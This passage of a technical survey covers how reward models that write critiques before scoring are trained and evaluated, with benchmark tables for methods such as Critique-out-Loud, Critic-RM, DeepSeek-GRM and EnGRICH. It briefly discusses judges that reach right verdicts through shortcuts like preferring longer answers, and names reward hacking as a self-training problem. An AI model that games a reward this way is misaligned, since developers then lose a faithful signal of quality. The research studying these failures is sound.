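| | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 26.8 | 69.5 | 59.1 | 73.9 | 57.3 |
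| | Command R+ (103B) | 30.7 | 71.5 | 61.8 | 81.4 | 61.4 |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 38.3 | 79.6 | 68.8 | 85.3 | 68.0 |
| Command R | none | 38.6 | 73.9 | 75.1 | 90.3 | 69.5 |
| | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 33.5 | 71.7 | 65.0 | 74.5 | 61.2 |
| | Command R+ (103B) | 30.7 | 77.0 | 64.1 | 72.8 | 61.1 |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 38.0 | 82.5 | 74.1 | 87.1 | 70.4 |

Stronger critics brought larger gains for the two base models, especially in reasoning, where GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised the LLaMA2-7B reward model's accuracy by 20.5 points. LLaMA2-7B-Chat's critiques lowered that reward model's accuracy in every category except chat, where it rose from far below chance to 56.7%, still close to guessing.

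Critiques helped Command R little and often made it less accurate. All six critics lowered its accuracy in chat, safety and reasoning, and Command R+ lowered it by 17.6 points in reasoning. Most critics raised its accuracy in hard chat, where the rejected answers are superficially attractive. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised overall accuracy by 0.9 points if the four categories count equally, but lowered it by 0.6 if every pair counts equally. On PandaLM, a separate test with human labels, they reduced accuracy from 63.4% to 51.3%. Ye and colleagues suggest that the critiques could add less because Command R already judged preferences well before they trained it as a reward model.

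The benefit also shrank with more preference data. Ye and colleagues trained further reward models on up to 200,000 pairs, with and without critiques from Command R+. The critiques helped most with 5,000 to 50,000 pairs, and by 200,000 the two versions scored about the same. A model trained on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques still beat one trained on 200,000 pairs without critiques, so they estimate that a pair with good critiques is worth about 40 without. This estimate counts only the saving on human labels. It leaves out the cost of GPT-4 critiques, which the reward model needs for every answer it scores, even after training.

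The starting model may also explain why CLoud's advantage shrank in a later test. Ankner and colleagues had started from base models. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which was already a finished chatbot, and retrained all the designs on the same preference data. On RewardBench, the plain reward model scored 86.4%, the design of Ye and colleagues 87.3% and CLoud 87.6%. CLoud's lead over the plain model was 1.2 points, compared with 5.84 in the earlier test. CLoud also led by 72.0% to 70.1% on CrossEval, a test that includes tasks combining two skills, but trailed by 64.8% to 65.1% on a set of human choices between Reddit answers. The preference data also differed from Ankner and colleagues', so the starting model may not be the only reason.

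### Extra computation or the teacher's knowledge

Critiques could help for two reasons. Writing one gives the reward model hundreds of extra passes through the network before it scores the response, which could help it detect mistakes. Critiques from a stronger model also pass on information from that model, such as which line of a proof is wrong. Comparing CLoud with the plain reward model can't separate these explanations, because CLoud had both the extra computation and the stronger model's critiques.

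Ye and colleagues tried to rule out simple transfer of knowledge from Command R+. They had it rate the test answers from 0 to 10 by itself and treated the results as an upper limit on what a reward model could learn from it. Command R+ scored only 6.7% on reasoning, while the base-model reward models that were given its critiques scored 70% and 81%. But guessing would score 50%. Command R+ fell so far below that because it often gave both answers the same number, and Ye and colleagues counted ties as errors. When it wrote a critique before rating, it produced fewer ties and scored 36.9%. The test shows that whole-number ratings are a crude way to compare similar answers, but it doesn't measure how much Command R+ knew.

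Ye and colleagues' main results are better evidence, and they suggest that critiques help by adding knowledge rather than computation. A one-paragraph critique adds about the same amount of text whoever writes it, yet the effect on the LLaMA2-7B reward model ranged from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 8.3, depending on the critic. In early experiments, a small number of human critiques worked slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo's. When Command R was both critic and starting model, which added computation but no outside knowledge, average accuracy fell from 69.5% to 65.8%.

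Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, ran the most direct test, and no stronger model took part in it. They started from Llama3.2-3B-Instruct and trained one reward model on the answers alone. For another, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct first wrote its thoughts about each answer, and the reward model read them along with the answer. In a third version, they trained the model to write more useful thoughts:

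| What the score depends on | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 69.2 | 58.7 | 77.2 |
| Answer and untrained thoughts | 69.1 | 59.6 | 78.1 |
| Answer and trained thoughts | 70.5 | 61.4 | 81.6 |

Untrained thoughts added less than a point, so extra computation helps little by itself, but trained thoughts added up to 4.4 points. A reward model can therefore benefit from reasoning without a teacher's knowledge. To train the thoughts, Feng and colleagues sampled four sets per answer, then made thoughts more likely if they led to a high score for a preferred answer and less likely if they led to a high score for a rejected one. The comparison is imperfect because the third version's score was the probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the answer was good, instead of the output of a separate scoring layer.

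Together, these experiments suggest that the important step is training the reward model to write critiques that improve its scores, using either a teacher's critiques or the preference labels themselves. In Yu and colleagues' tests, a model trained on its own critiques, selected partly by whether they agreed with the known preferences, reached 90.5% on RewardBench, ahead of CLoud. Nobody has measured how much of CLoud's original gains came from writing critiques and how much from having a stronger teacher. Separating the two would require training a version of CLoud on the same pairs with critiques from a model no stronger than itself.

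### What later reward models kept

Newer models have surpassed CLoud's 2024 scores. Yu and colleagues read the 70B CLoud model's RewardBench score from the published chart as about 83%, which implies about 77% for the plain model. In October 2024, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a scalar model of the same size, averaged 94.1%. *Think Twice* (2025) lists a scalar model at 95.1% and concludes that models that critique before scoring do not consistently beat scalar ones.

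The basic design, a critique followed by a scoring layer, has lasted longer. *MM-RLHF* (2025) applied it to models that handle images as well as text, basing the critiques on human annotators' comments instead of a stronger model's. The comments were too brief to help much, so the team trained the model on enhanced versions. The scoring layer took these enhanced critiques as input during training and the model's own critiques in use. This arrangement lowered accuracy in Ankner and colleagues' experiments.

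*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces LatentRM, a system that writes new critiques at every training step and learns from them immediately. CLoud, by contrast, replaces the teacher's critiques with its own only once, before the scoring layer is added, and these become outdated as training changes the model. LatentRM samples several critiques for each prompt and reinforces those that lead the scoring layer to give the correct ranking a higher probability. No teacher writes critiques, but GPT-4 still supplied some of the labels because part of the training data comes from UltraFeedback.

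Lee, Bai and colleagues compared the designs using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They measured how well two rankings match, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Across all the test data, LatentRM scored 0.712, compared with 0.673 for a plain scalar model and 0.588 for a model that wrote its scores as text. Another version, which trained the critiques and the scoring layer with separate objectives, reached 0.706, so linking the two directly added little.

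The gains also varied by subject, as they did in Ye and colleagues' study. On science and code prompts, where each item has two answers, LatentRM's result is equivalent to a rise in pairwise accuracy from 80.0% to 85.6%. On safety prompts, it is equivalent to a fall from 96.5% to 92.5%.

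## Critic-RM and DeepSeek-GRM: critiques selected by agreement with known preferences

Critique-out-Loud needed a stronger model's critiques to get started. In November 2024 Yu and colleagues objected that such critiques are expensive to collect at scale, and that the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to collect them from. They proposed using preference labels to select critiques. A model writes many critiques of the same answers, each ending in a score or verdict, and the developer trains the model on the critiques whose score or verdict agrees with the known label.

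Developers use the labels in two ways. In rejection sampling, they discard critiques with wrong verdicts and train the model to imitate the rest. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new critiques and receives a reward for each right verdict.

### Critic-RM

Yu and colleagues' reward model, Critic-RM, writes a critique and then computes a score, as a Critique-out-Loud model does. They built it from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which also wrote all the critiques, in four steps:

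1. Llama wrote ten critiques of each answer in a preference pair, each with a score from 1 to 10.
2. The researchers averaged each answer's ten scores and dropped the pair unless the preferred answer had the higher average.
3. Llama refined the critiques of the remaining pairs. In one version of Critic-RM, it summarised them into new critiques. In the other, it rated each critique from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept the best two.
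4. The model learned from the critiques and the preference labels together.

The filter in step 2 keeps or discards whole pairs. If the preferred answer averages 7.2 and the rejected one 6.5, the filter keeps all the pair's critiques, even one with a score of 4 for the preferred answer. Step 3 can remove such outliers, but it relies on Llama to evaluate its own critiques.

Writing critiques improves with several passes over varied examples, while a scoring layer tends to overfit after one. Yu and colleagues therefore changed the balance between the two goals during training:

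loss = λ × critique loss + (1 − λ) × Bradley-Terry loss

The weight λ stays at 1 for the first pass through the data, then falls steadily to 0.1 during the second, so the model learns to critique before it learns to score. Reversing the order or keeping λ constant gave worse results.

The version of Critic-RM that rated its critiques scored 90.5% on RewardBench, 4.1 points above the plain scalar model trained on the same pairs. The version that summarised them scored 89.6%. Averaging the scores from 32 critiques raised these results to 91.0% and 90.5%. Training on every pair, without the filter, lowered accuracy, particularly in hard chat. Critic-RM needed only a tenth of the labelled pairs to outperform the plain model.

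The critiques also made the model less sensitive to formatting. In one set of RewardBench mathematics questions, people wrote most of the right answers and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones, and the right and wrong answers marked their final results differently. When Yu and colleagues changed the wrong answers to mark their results the same way as the right ones, the plain model's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.9%, while both versions of Critic-RM lost less than one percentage point.

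### Self-Taught Evaluators: pairs with a built-in label

Critic-RM still needs preference labels, most of which came from people. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) avoids human labels by constructing pairs in which one answer should be worse. Wang and colleagues took 20,582 reasoning prompts from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from Mistral, answered each prompt, then wrote a similar but different prompt and answered that too. If the original prompt asks for a week of meals for a diabetic, the altered one might ask for a week of vegetarian meals. The second answer may be well written, but it doesn't answer the original prompt, so Wang and colleagues labelled it worse.

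Nobody checked these labels individually, and some are probably wrong because an answer to a related question can also be a good answer to the original.

The judge was a version of Llama-3-70B-Instruct that reads both answers, reasons in writing and names the better one. For each pair, Wang and colleagues sampled up to 15 judgments, discarded those with the wrong verdict and kept one of the rest at random. If all the verdicts were wrong, they dropped the pair. They trained Llama on the selected judgments, used the trained model to write new ones, and repeated the process for five rounds, starting from the original Llama each time. RewardBench accuracy rose as follows:

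| Judge | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, untrained | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| After round 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| After round 3 | 87.5 | 97.2 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 83.9 |
| After round 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| Same method, human labels | 85.6 | 96.9 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |

The judge, Llama, was trained only partly on its own judgments. Mixtral wrote the answers and also the judgments for the first round, which produced 8.5 of the 12.9 points gained. Llama's own judgments produced the other 4.4 points over four rounds. Mixtral was about as strong as Llama, so the gains did not depend on a stronger model.

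The last row of the table comes from HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 human annotations. The constructed pairs gave a higher overall score, but the human-labelled pairs gave a reasoning score 5.7 points higher, even though the constructed pairs came from reasoning prompts.

Some of the 25-point gain in hard chat may come from the training pairs resembling the test pairs. About half of RewardBench's hard chat items come from parts of an earlier test, LLMBar, in which the wrong answer was written for a slightly different instruction, as in the training pairs. The gains were smaller elsewhere. Agreement with human judgments on MT-Bench rose from 77.8% to 78.9%, and accuracy on held-out HelpSteer2 pairs rose from 65.5% to 71.0%.

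### DeepSeek-GRM: criteria, critiques and votes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, had the judge choose its own criteria as well. DeepSeek-GRM reads a prompt with any number of answers and writes a list of principles, which are criteria suited to that prompt. It then critiques the answers against these principles and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10, without a separate scoring layer.

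A preliminary test on RewardBench's hard chat items suggested that the choice of principles matters. Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, scored 59.1% without principles and 64.0% with principles it wrote itself. It scored 68.0% with principles that GPT-4o had written and that had led GPT-4o to the right verdict. This last score is biased upward because the researchers used the test items' own labels to select those principles. Still, the result gave them a reason to train a model to write better principles.

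In the first of two training stages, Liu and colleagues sampled principles and critiques several times for each prompt and discarded the samples that didn't score the best answer highest. They also dropped prompts on which every sample was right, since the model would learn little from such easy ones. The models rarely found the best answer for some prompts, so the researchers also tried telling them in the instructions which answer was best. Critiques written with this hint sometimes skipped the analysis, especially on reasoning tasks.

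The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model received +1 if it scored the best answer strictly higher than all the others, and −1 otherwise. If a prompt had only one answer, the score had to equal the known rating. The reward was based only on the scores, so training could improve the principles and critiques only through their effect on the scores.

The model writes new principles each time it runs, so repeated runs judge the same answers by different criteria. Liu and colleagues shuffled the answers, sampled up to 32 judgments and added up the scores. If one answer gets 7, 8 and 7 in three samples and another gets 7, 6 and 8, the first wins by 22 to 21, although the two tied in one sample and the second scored higher in another. The researchers also trained a scalar model, which they call a meta reward model, to predict whether a judgment is right. They then added up only the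 scores from the half of the 32 judgments that this model rated highest.

They compared designs that all started from Gemma-2-27B and used all the training data each design could accept. RMB tests helpfulness and harmlessness. PPE has one part with human preferences and one with questions that have checkable answers:

| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE, preferences | PPE, checkable | RMB | Average |
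|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Critique-out-Loud | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best 16 of 32 | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

With one judgment, DeepSeek-GRM led the Bradley-Terry model by only 1.3 points on average and trailed it on both parts of PPE. The Bradley-Terry model was 6.9 points better on questions with checkable answers, and still 3.5 points better when DeepSeek-GRM wrote 32 judgments. Written critiques therefore don't guarantee an advantage on such questions. DeepSeek-GRM's average was higher mainly because the Bradley-Terry model did poorly on RMB.

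Repeated sampling helped DeepSeek-GRM more than it helped the other designs. Going from one sampled judgment to eight raised its average by 2.7 points, compared with 0.6 for an LLM judge and 0.3 for Critique-out-Loud, whose scores varied little even when its critiques changed. Adding up 32 judgments without the meta reward model gave 71.0%, and using the meta reward model added another 1.8 points. On RewardBench, 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter model did about as well as one judgment from a 671-billion-parameter version, though the votes need 32 times as much generated text.

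Liu and colleagues describe the models that wrote the first-stage samples only as "pretrained GRMs", which could include models stronger than Gemma. But the system doesn't depend heavily on those samples. When the researchers skipped them and went straight to reinforcement learning, the average rose from 66.1% to 68.7%, compared with 69.9% for the full method, so more than two-thirds of the gain came without example critiques. *Reward Reasoning Models*, which introduced the RRM-32B judge, also describes reinforcement learning without example reasoning.

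### Mix-GRM: a strong teacher makes the filter less important

*Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) returned to using a larger model as a teacher. In its method, Mix-GRM, DeepSeek-V3 writes the first critiques for a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B-Base. The researchers tried two ways of organising these critiques. A breadth critique combines the criteria from several separate critiques, so it covers more aspects of the answers. In a depth critique, the model first solves the problem and then judges the answers against that solution.

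Training on breadth critiques alone raised accuracy on preference questions by 1.1 points compared with training on ordinary critiques, but lowered it by 2.0 points on questions with correct answers. Training on depth critiques alone lowered accuracy on preference questions by 2.3 points and raised it by 0.6 points on questions with correct answers. Mix-GRM was trained on breadth critiques for preference questions and depth critiques for questions with correct answers, and its accuracy rose by 1.8 and 1.3 points respectively.

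Reinforcement learning on 21,000 labelled pairs then raised the judge's average over five tests from 75.1% to 79.4%. The reward depended only on the verdict, but the share of critiques whose structure suited the question also rose, from 73% to 95%. Outcome labels can therefore improve a judge's reasoning, at least when it can already use a suitable method and only needs to use it more often.

Filtering the first critiques made little difference. Training on 9,000 critiques with verified verdicts gave 70.1%, compared with 69.8% for 9,000 unfiltered ones. About 87% of DeepSeek-V3's critiques already had the right verdict, so a filter had few errors to remove. Critic-RM, however, learned from its own critiques and lost accuracy without its filter. The filtering methods differed, but together the two experiments suggest that selection matters more when the critic is weaker.

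Mix-GRM did much better than DeepSeek-GRM's 16-billion-parameter version, which averaged 65.2%, and better than an early Skywork scalar model, which averaged 76.5%. It did not match newer scalar models. It scored 82.7% on RM-Bench and 77.5% on RewardBench 2, about ten points and seven points below Skywork-Reward-V2, which is the same size. DeepSeek-V3.2, a newer version of Mix-GRM's teacher, averaged 86.4% as a prompted judge on the same five tests.

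### Right verdicts from wrong critiques

All these methods accept a critique if its verdict is right, even if its reasons are wrong. A critic may choose the correct answer to a chemistry question because that answer has more headings. This happens often because there are only two answers to choose from. Suppose 60% of a judge's critiques are sound and lead to the right verdict, while the other 40% are unsound and lead to the right verdict half the time. Then 80% of the critiques pass the filter, and a quarter of those are unsound.

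Taking more samples can make the problem worse. Wang and colleagues kept a pair if at least one of up to 15 judgments was right. A judge that guessed independently each time would fail that test on only one pair in 32,768, so even pairs on which the judge is only guessing can supply training examples. Reinforcement learning is less vulnerable to guessing, because the effects of lucky and unlucky guesses tend to cancel out. But it rewards a shortcut that is right more often than not, such as choosing the longer answer.

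*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) uses human critiques to reward good reasons as well as right verdicts. Its training data has 60,000 preference pairs. Of these, 12,000 come from the HelpSteer3 dataset and include human-written critiques, while the other 48,000 have only labels.

A helper model learns from the human critiques to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should make. A second helper checks the judge's critique against the list and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. The quality score is:

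quality = 2 × matched / (2 × matched + missing + 2 × incorrect)

A critique that matches three of five points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or about 0.67. An incorrect point lowers the score more than a missing one. The judge's reward is 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 plus a multiple of the quality score for a right one. The reward for a wrong verdict is therefore never higher than for a right one, however good the critique, and better-argued right verdicts get higher rewards.

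If all of the judge's verdicts on a pair are wrong, they earn the same reward and the judge learns nothing from them. EnGRICH then shows the judge one of its failed critiques with the list of key points and the marks, but not the correct verdict, and asks for a revision. If the new verdict is right, the revision replaces the failed critique. This gives the judge some help on pairs it can't solve, but avoids the direct hint that led to superficial critiques in DeepSeek-GRM's training. Once trained, the judge works without either helper.

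Li and colleagues measure how often a judge reaches the right verdict for bad reasons. They compare its critiques with human ones on the pairs it decided correctly, and count a critique as unreliable if its agreement with the human's core arguments is 0.5 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. For a judge built from Gemma3-12B, 17.1% of right verdicts had unreliable critiques. When the researchers removed the reward for quality but kept the guided revisions, the figure was 25.8%. Accuracy on HelpSteer3 pairs differed by one point, 77.7% compared with 76.7%, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown little of this difference.

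Judges trained with the full method also chose the better answer more often. Across seven tests, the Gemma judge averaged 70.3%, compared with 67.4% when trained with rewards for only the verdict and format. For a smaller judge built from Qwen3-4B, the averages were 69.2% and 65.9%.

The measure can count a critique as unreliable for giving a good reason that the human annotator didn't mention. A second measure scores the overlap between the judge's points and the human's from 0 to 100, and the Gemma judge scored only 19.4. That could mean that its critiques are still poor, or that people and models often give different good reasons for the same choice.

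The other weakness is that GPT-5.5 decides whether the critiques agree, so errors in its judgment affect the results. EnGRICH also uses an outside model in training, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which turned the human critiques into lists of key points and supplied the marks that the second helper learned from. The human critiques limit how much Qwen3.7-Max can add of its own, but EnGRICH still needs a strong model.

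One result doesn't depend on GPT-5.5's judgments. Li and colleagues used the Gemma judges to train a small chatbot and tested it on IFEval, where programs check whether answers follow exact instructions. Training with EnGRICH as the judge raised the chatbot's score from 84.8% to 87.1%, while training with the judge that had neither the quality reward nor the revisions lowered it to 83.7%. This suggests that better critiques also gave the chatbot a better training signal.

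### Whether the strongest model can do without a teacher

These systems differ in how much they relied on other models:

| System | Starting model | Source of the first critiques | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic-RM | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | the starting model | mostly people, plus synthetic mathematics and safety pairs |
| Self-Taught Evaluators | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Mixtral 8x22B | built into the pairs that Mixtral wrote |
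| DeepSeek-GRM | Gemma-2-27B | "pretrained GRMs" | existing preference data |
| Mix-GRM | Qwen3-8B-Base | DeepSeek-V3 | existing preference data |
| EnGRICH | Qwen3-4B or Gemma3-12B | the starting model, graded against key points derived with Qwen3.7-Max | existing preference data |

Critic-RM's results are the best answer to Yu and colleagues' own objection. It scored 90.5% on RewardBench, while Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, the largest model in the same family, scored 84.1% as a prompted judge. A model can therefore judge better than a stronger model in its family without using that model's critiques. The preference labels explain part of that lead, since the plain scalar model also beat the 405B judge, by 2.3 points. Adding self-written critiques raised the score by another 4.1 points.

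But Yu and colleagues tested only one starting model, and it was not the strongest available. None of these studies trained a leading model of its time on its own selected critiques and measured the improvement. Liu and colleagues came closest by training a judge from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. They used it to compare adding votes with using a larger model, and that comparison doesn't show how much the larger model's judgment improved.

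The objection also assumes that a useful teacher must be stronger than its student. The first round of Self-Taught Evaluators suggests otherwise, since judgments from a model of similar strength produced most of the gain. Selection needs a critic that is sometimes right and a label that shows when it is right. If every sampled verdict on a pair is wrong, selection alone leaves no critiques for that pair, and hints or guided revisions are needed to produce a correct one.

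A leading developer may therefore find it harder to get reliable labels than to find a teacher. If a question has a checkable answer, its label can be right even if no person or model judges well. But on open-ended questions where the model already judges better than the annotators, the filter would discard some of the model's good critiques and keep some that defend the annotators' mistakes.

Some recent work also tries to reduce the need for labels. *GRAM-R²* describes a way to train a reward model's reasoning on unlabelled data. *ConsistRM* (Liang, 2026) generates labels from the consistency of the model's own verdicts over time, and also rewards critiques that agree with one another. This beat ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning by an average of 1.5% on five benchmarks. The paper lists instability and reward hacking as common problems with self-training. Consistency also can't detect every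 error, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer would still be consistent.

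## Whether a more accurate judge trains a better model

Most of the results so far measure how often a judge picks the better of two fixed answers. Developers care about this accuracy mainly as a predictor of how good a policy the judge will train, but it predicts that only partly. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that more accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, but that about equally accurate ones could produce considerably different policies. Accuracy also predicted the results of best-of-n selection better than those of reinforcement learning.

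The link looks even weaker in a larger comparison. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, chosen to cover a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They measured improvement with another reward model, but the trends were similar when they used a GPT model as the judge.

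Two experiments from the second half of 2026 found the same gap in generative reward models, for different reasons.

### An advantage lost between ranking and scoring

In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar and a generative reward model from the same starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the same 40,500 preference pairs from HelpSteer3. The generative model also learned from the annotators' written explanations, which the scalar model could not use, and it ranked answers much better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

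Wang and colleagues then used each reward model to train a policy built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the policy won 27.4% of comparisons with an older GPT-4 before reinforcement learning. It won 30.5% after training with the scalar model and 31.4% after training with the generative one, so most of the generative model's advantage had disappeared.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), needs a score for each of the eight answers it samples to a prompt, but the generative model only picks the better of two answers. The usual workaround is to compare each sampled answer with a reference answer, the one to which the policy assigns the highest probability. The score is the probability the generative model assigns to the sampled answer being better.

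This works badly when the judge reasons first. The reasoning usually determines the verdict before the judge states it, so the probability is close to 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues measured this in a related model that rates one answer at a time. The probability was below 0.1 for 42.3% of answers and above 0.9 for 46.0%, leaving only 11.7% in between.

Suppose five of the eight answers beat the reference. Those five all score about 1 and the other three about 0, so the policy can't learn which of the five is best, although the judge could have ranked them. Any small difference, such as 0.98 against 0.99, may reflect the judge's confidence more than the answers' quality. Limiting the probabilities, as Bai and colleagues did, would make the scores less extreme but wouldn't rank the five answers. Removing the judge's reasoning makes the probabilities more varied but gives up the benefit of reasoning,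 and in Wang and colleagues' test it raised the policy's win rate by only one point, to 32.4%.

### Rewarding an answer for the comparisons it wins

Wang and colleagues' solution is to have the judge compare the sampled answers with one another. Each answer's reward is 0.1 times the number of other answers it beats. Because a judge that reasons can change its verdict from one run to the next, they can also run each comparison eight times and take the majority. Suppose the votes on four answers come out like this:

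| Comparison | Votes | Winner | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 8–0 | A | 8 |
| A and B | 7–1 | A | 6 |
| B and D | 7–1 | B | 6 |
| B and C | 6–2 | B | 4 |
| C and D | 6–2 | C | 4 |
| C and A | 5–3 | C | 2 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so the preferences form a cycle. A, B and C have two wins each, so all three would get a reward of 0.2, while D would get 0. To break the cycle, the algorithm accepts verdicts in order of margin, starting with the largest, and rejects any that contradict those already accepted. Once it has accepted that A beats B and B beats C, A must rank above C, so it rejects C's narrow win over A. The final order is A, B, C, D, and the rewards are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. This order contradicts 11 of the 48 votes, fewer than any other order would.

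The repair changes what the policy learns, even though the average reward is 0.15 either way. Without the repair, A, B and C are equally far above the average, so training makes all three more likely. The repair moves C below the average, so training makes it less likely. Leaving out the repair lowered the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate by 0.6 points with 3-billion-parameter judges and by 1.9 points with 8-billion-parameter judges.

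Wang and colleagues argue that the number of wins also reflects how far apart the answers are. After the repair, it can't reflect this, because the four answers in every group get 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, whether the best is much better than the worst or only slightly better.

A second version of the method avoids this problem. It compares each sampled answer with eight fixed answers, called anchors, which a reference model wrote in advance. Several good answers can then all get high rewards, and the standard stays the same as the policy improves. The table shows the results with 8-billion-parameter judges. The judge calls follow from the published settings, with eight sampled answers per prompt:

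| Source of the reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training time (hours) | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHardV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 8 | 8.2 | 33.2 | 7.4 |
| Probability, with reasoning | 8 | 10.5 | 35.8 | 7.8 |
| Probability, without reasoning | 8 | – | 35.1 | 8.0 |
| Wins over other samples | 28 | 13.2 | 38.7 | 9.0 |
| Wins over other samples, 8 votes | 224 | 15.2 | 40.0 | 10.4 |
| Wins over anchors | 64 | 10.6 | 39.4 | 11.0 |
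| Wins over anchors, 8 votes | 512 | 11.8 | 41.3 | 11.2 |

The headline gains measure the best ranking method against the better of the two probability methods on each test. Scores rise from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 8.0% to 11.2% on ArenaHardV2, a newer version of Arena-Hard, but the best ranking method needs 64 times as many judge calls.

Comparing eight samples with eight anchors takes more calls than comparing the samples with one another, although Wang and colleagues present anchors as the less computationally demanding version. Anchors save calls only when there are fewer than half as many anchors as other samples to compare each sample with. The run with 512 calls per prompt took less time than the run with 28, so the reported training times are a poor guide to how long each method would take on other hardware.

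Extra computation alone doesn't explain the ranking methods' gains. In a test with 3-billion-parameter judges, Wang and colleagues gave the probability method as many judge calls as the ranking methods. It reached 32.8% with majority voting and 30.1% with averaged probabilities, compared with 36.4% for ranking by wins over other samples and 35.8% for ranking by wins over anchors. The difference was much smaller on mathematics questions, where the probability method reached 45.2% with majority voting and the two ranking methods reached 45.6% and 46.4%.

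In these results, a judge's accuracy alone did not determine how good a policy it trained. The same generative model, with the same accuracy on fixed pairs, trained a policy that won 31.4% or 36.4% of comparisons, depending on how its verdicts were converted into scores.

Comparing every pair of answers takes a lot of compute in larger groups, since sixteen answers already make 120 pairs. *IRPM* (2026) therefore trains a generative reward model to score answers separately. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the comparisons but organises them as tournaments, in which only the winners of each round advance. It trains a 7-billion-parameter policy to write research reports, with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as an external judge.

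After one pass through the data, the best policy trained on separate scores reached 42.8 points on a test of such reports. Comparing all pairs gave 46.3, and the best tournament gave 52.3. After a second pass, separate scores and all-pairs comparison were about level, at 50.7 and 50.6, while the best tournament reached 55.1. That tournament used 24 judge calls per prompt, against 28 for all pairs, although each call covered four reports. Yang and colleagues tried ten tournament settings, and after the second pass their results ranged from 46.0 to 55.1 with no clear pattern, so picking the best of ten probably accounts for some of the lead. The same judge supplied the rewards and graded the test.

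Leading developers have adopted similar methods. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports that the makers of the Chinese model Kimi K3 use a judge that writes criteria for a task and then ranks the answers in a tournament of pairwise comparisons.

### LitBench: judges trained on Reddit votes

The other 2026 experiment concerns creative writing, where no program can check an answer and people often disagree. Its preference pairs come from the *LitBench* dataset, which Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built from a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to prompts and vote on them.

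Votes are a noisy measure of quality, so Fein and colleagues filtered the pairs. Every story needed at least 10 upvotes, and they dropped pairs with similar vote totals. The winning story also had to be the later one, so that it couldn't have won just by being visible for longer. Longer stories still won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. This left 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs.

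They compared reward models trained on these pairs with prompted judges, which had no training on them:

| Judge | Agreement with Reddit votes |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model, Llama 8B | 78% |
| Generative model, verdict only, Qwen 7B | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73% |
| Generative model trained on GPT-4.1's reasoning | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 71% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70% |
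| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 58% |

Small trained models beat the strongest prompted judges of early 2025 by five points or more. The trained models had an advantage because they had learned this forum's tastes. Fein and colleagues tried to reduce that advantage by testing several prompts for the judges, including some that asked which story would get more upvotes. A generative model trained to imitate GPT-4.1's reasoning was less accurate than one trained on the verdicts alone.

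The trained model did less well on stories written by language models. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and their Bradley-Terry model picked the best and worst. Crowdworkers preferred the model's best story 57% of the time and its worst 41% of the time. That is a small margin between the best and worst of 64 stories, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. In training, a judge would also be scoring a language model's stories, so its accuracy on human-written pairs may overstate how well it can guide the policy.

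### More accurate judges, weaker policies

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* with judges of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Asking people to compare thousands of new stories would have been too expensive, so they first trained a reference evaluator to do it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 LitBench pairs to give a verdict without reasoning, and it agreed with Reddit's votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

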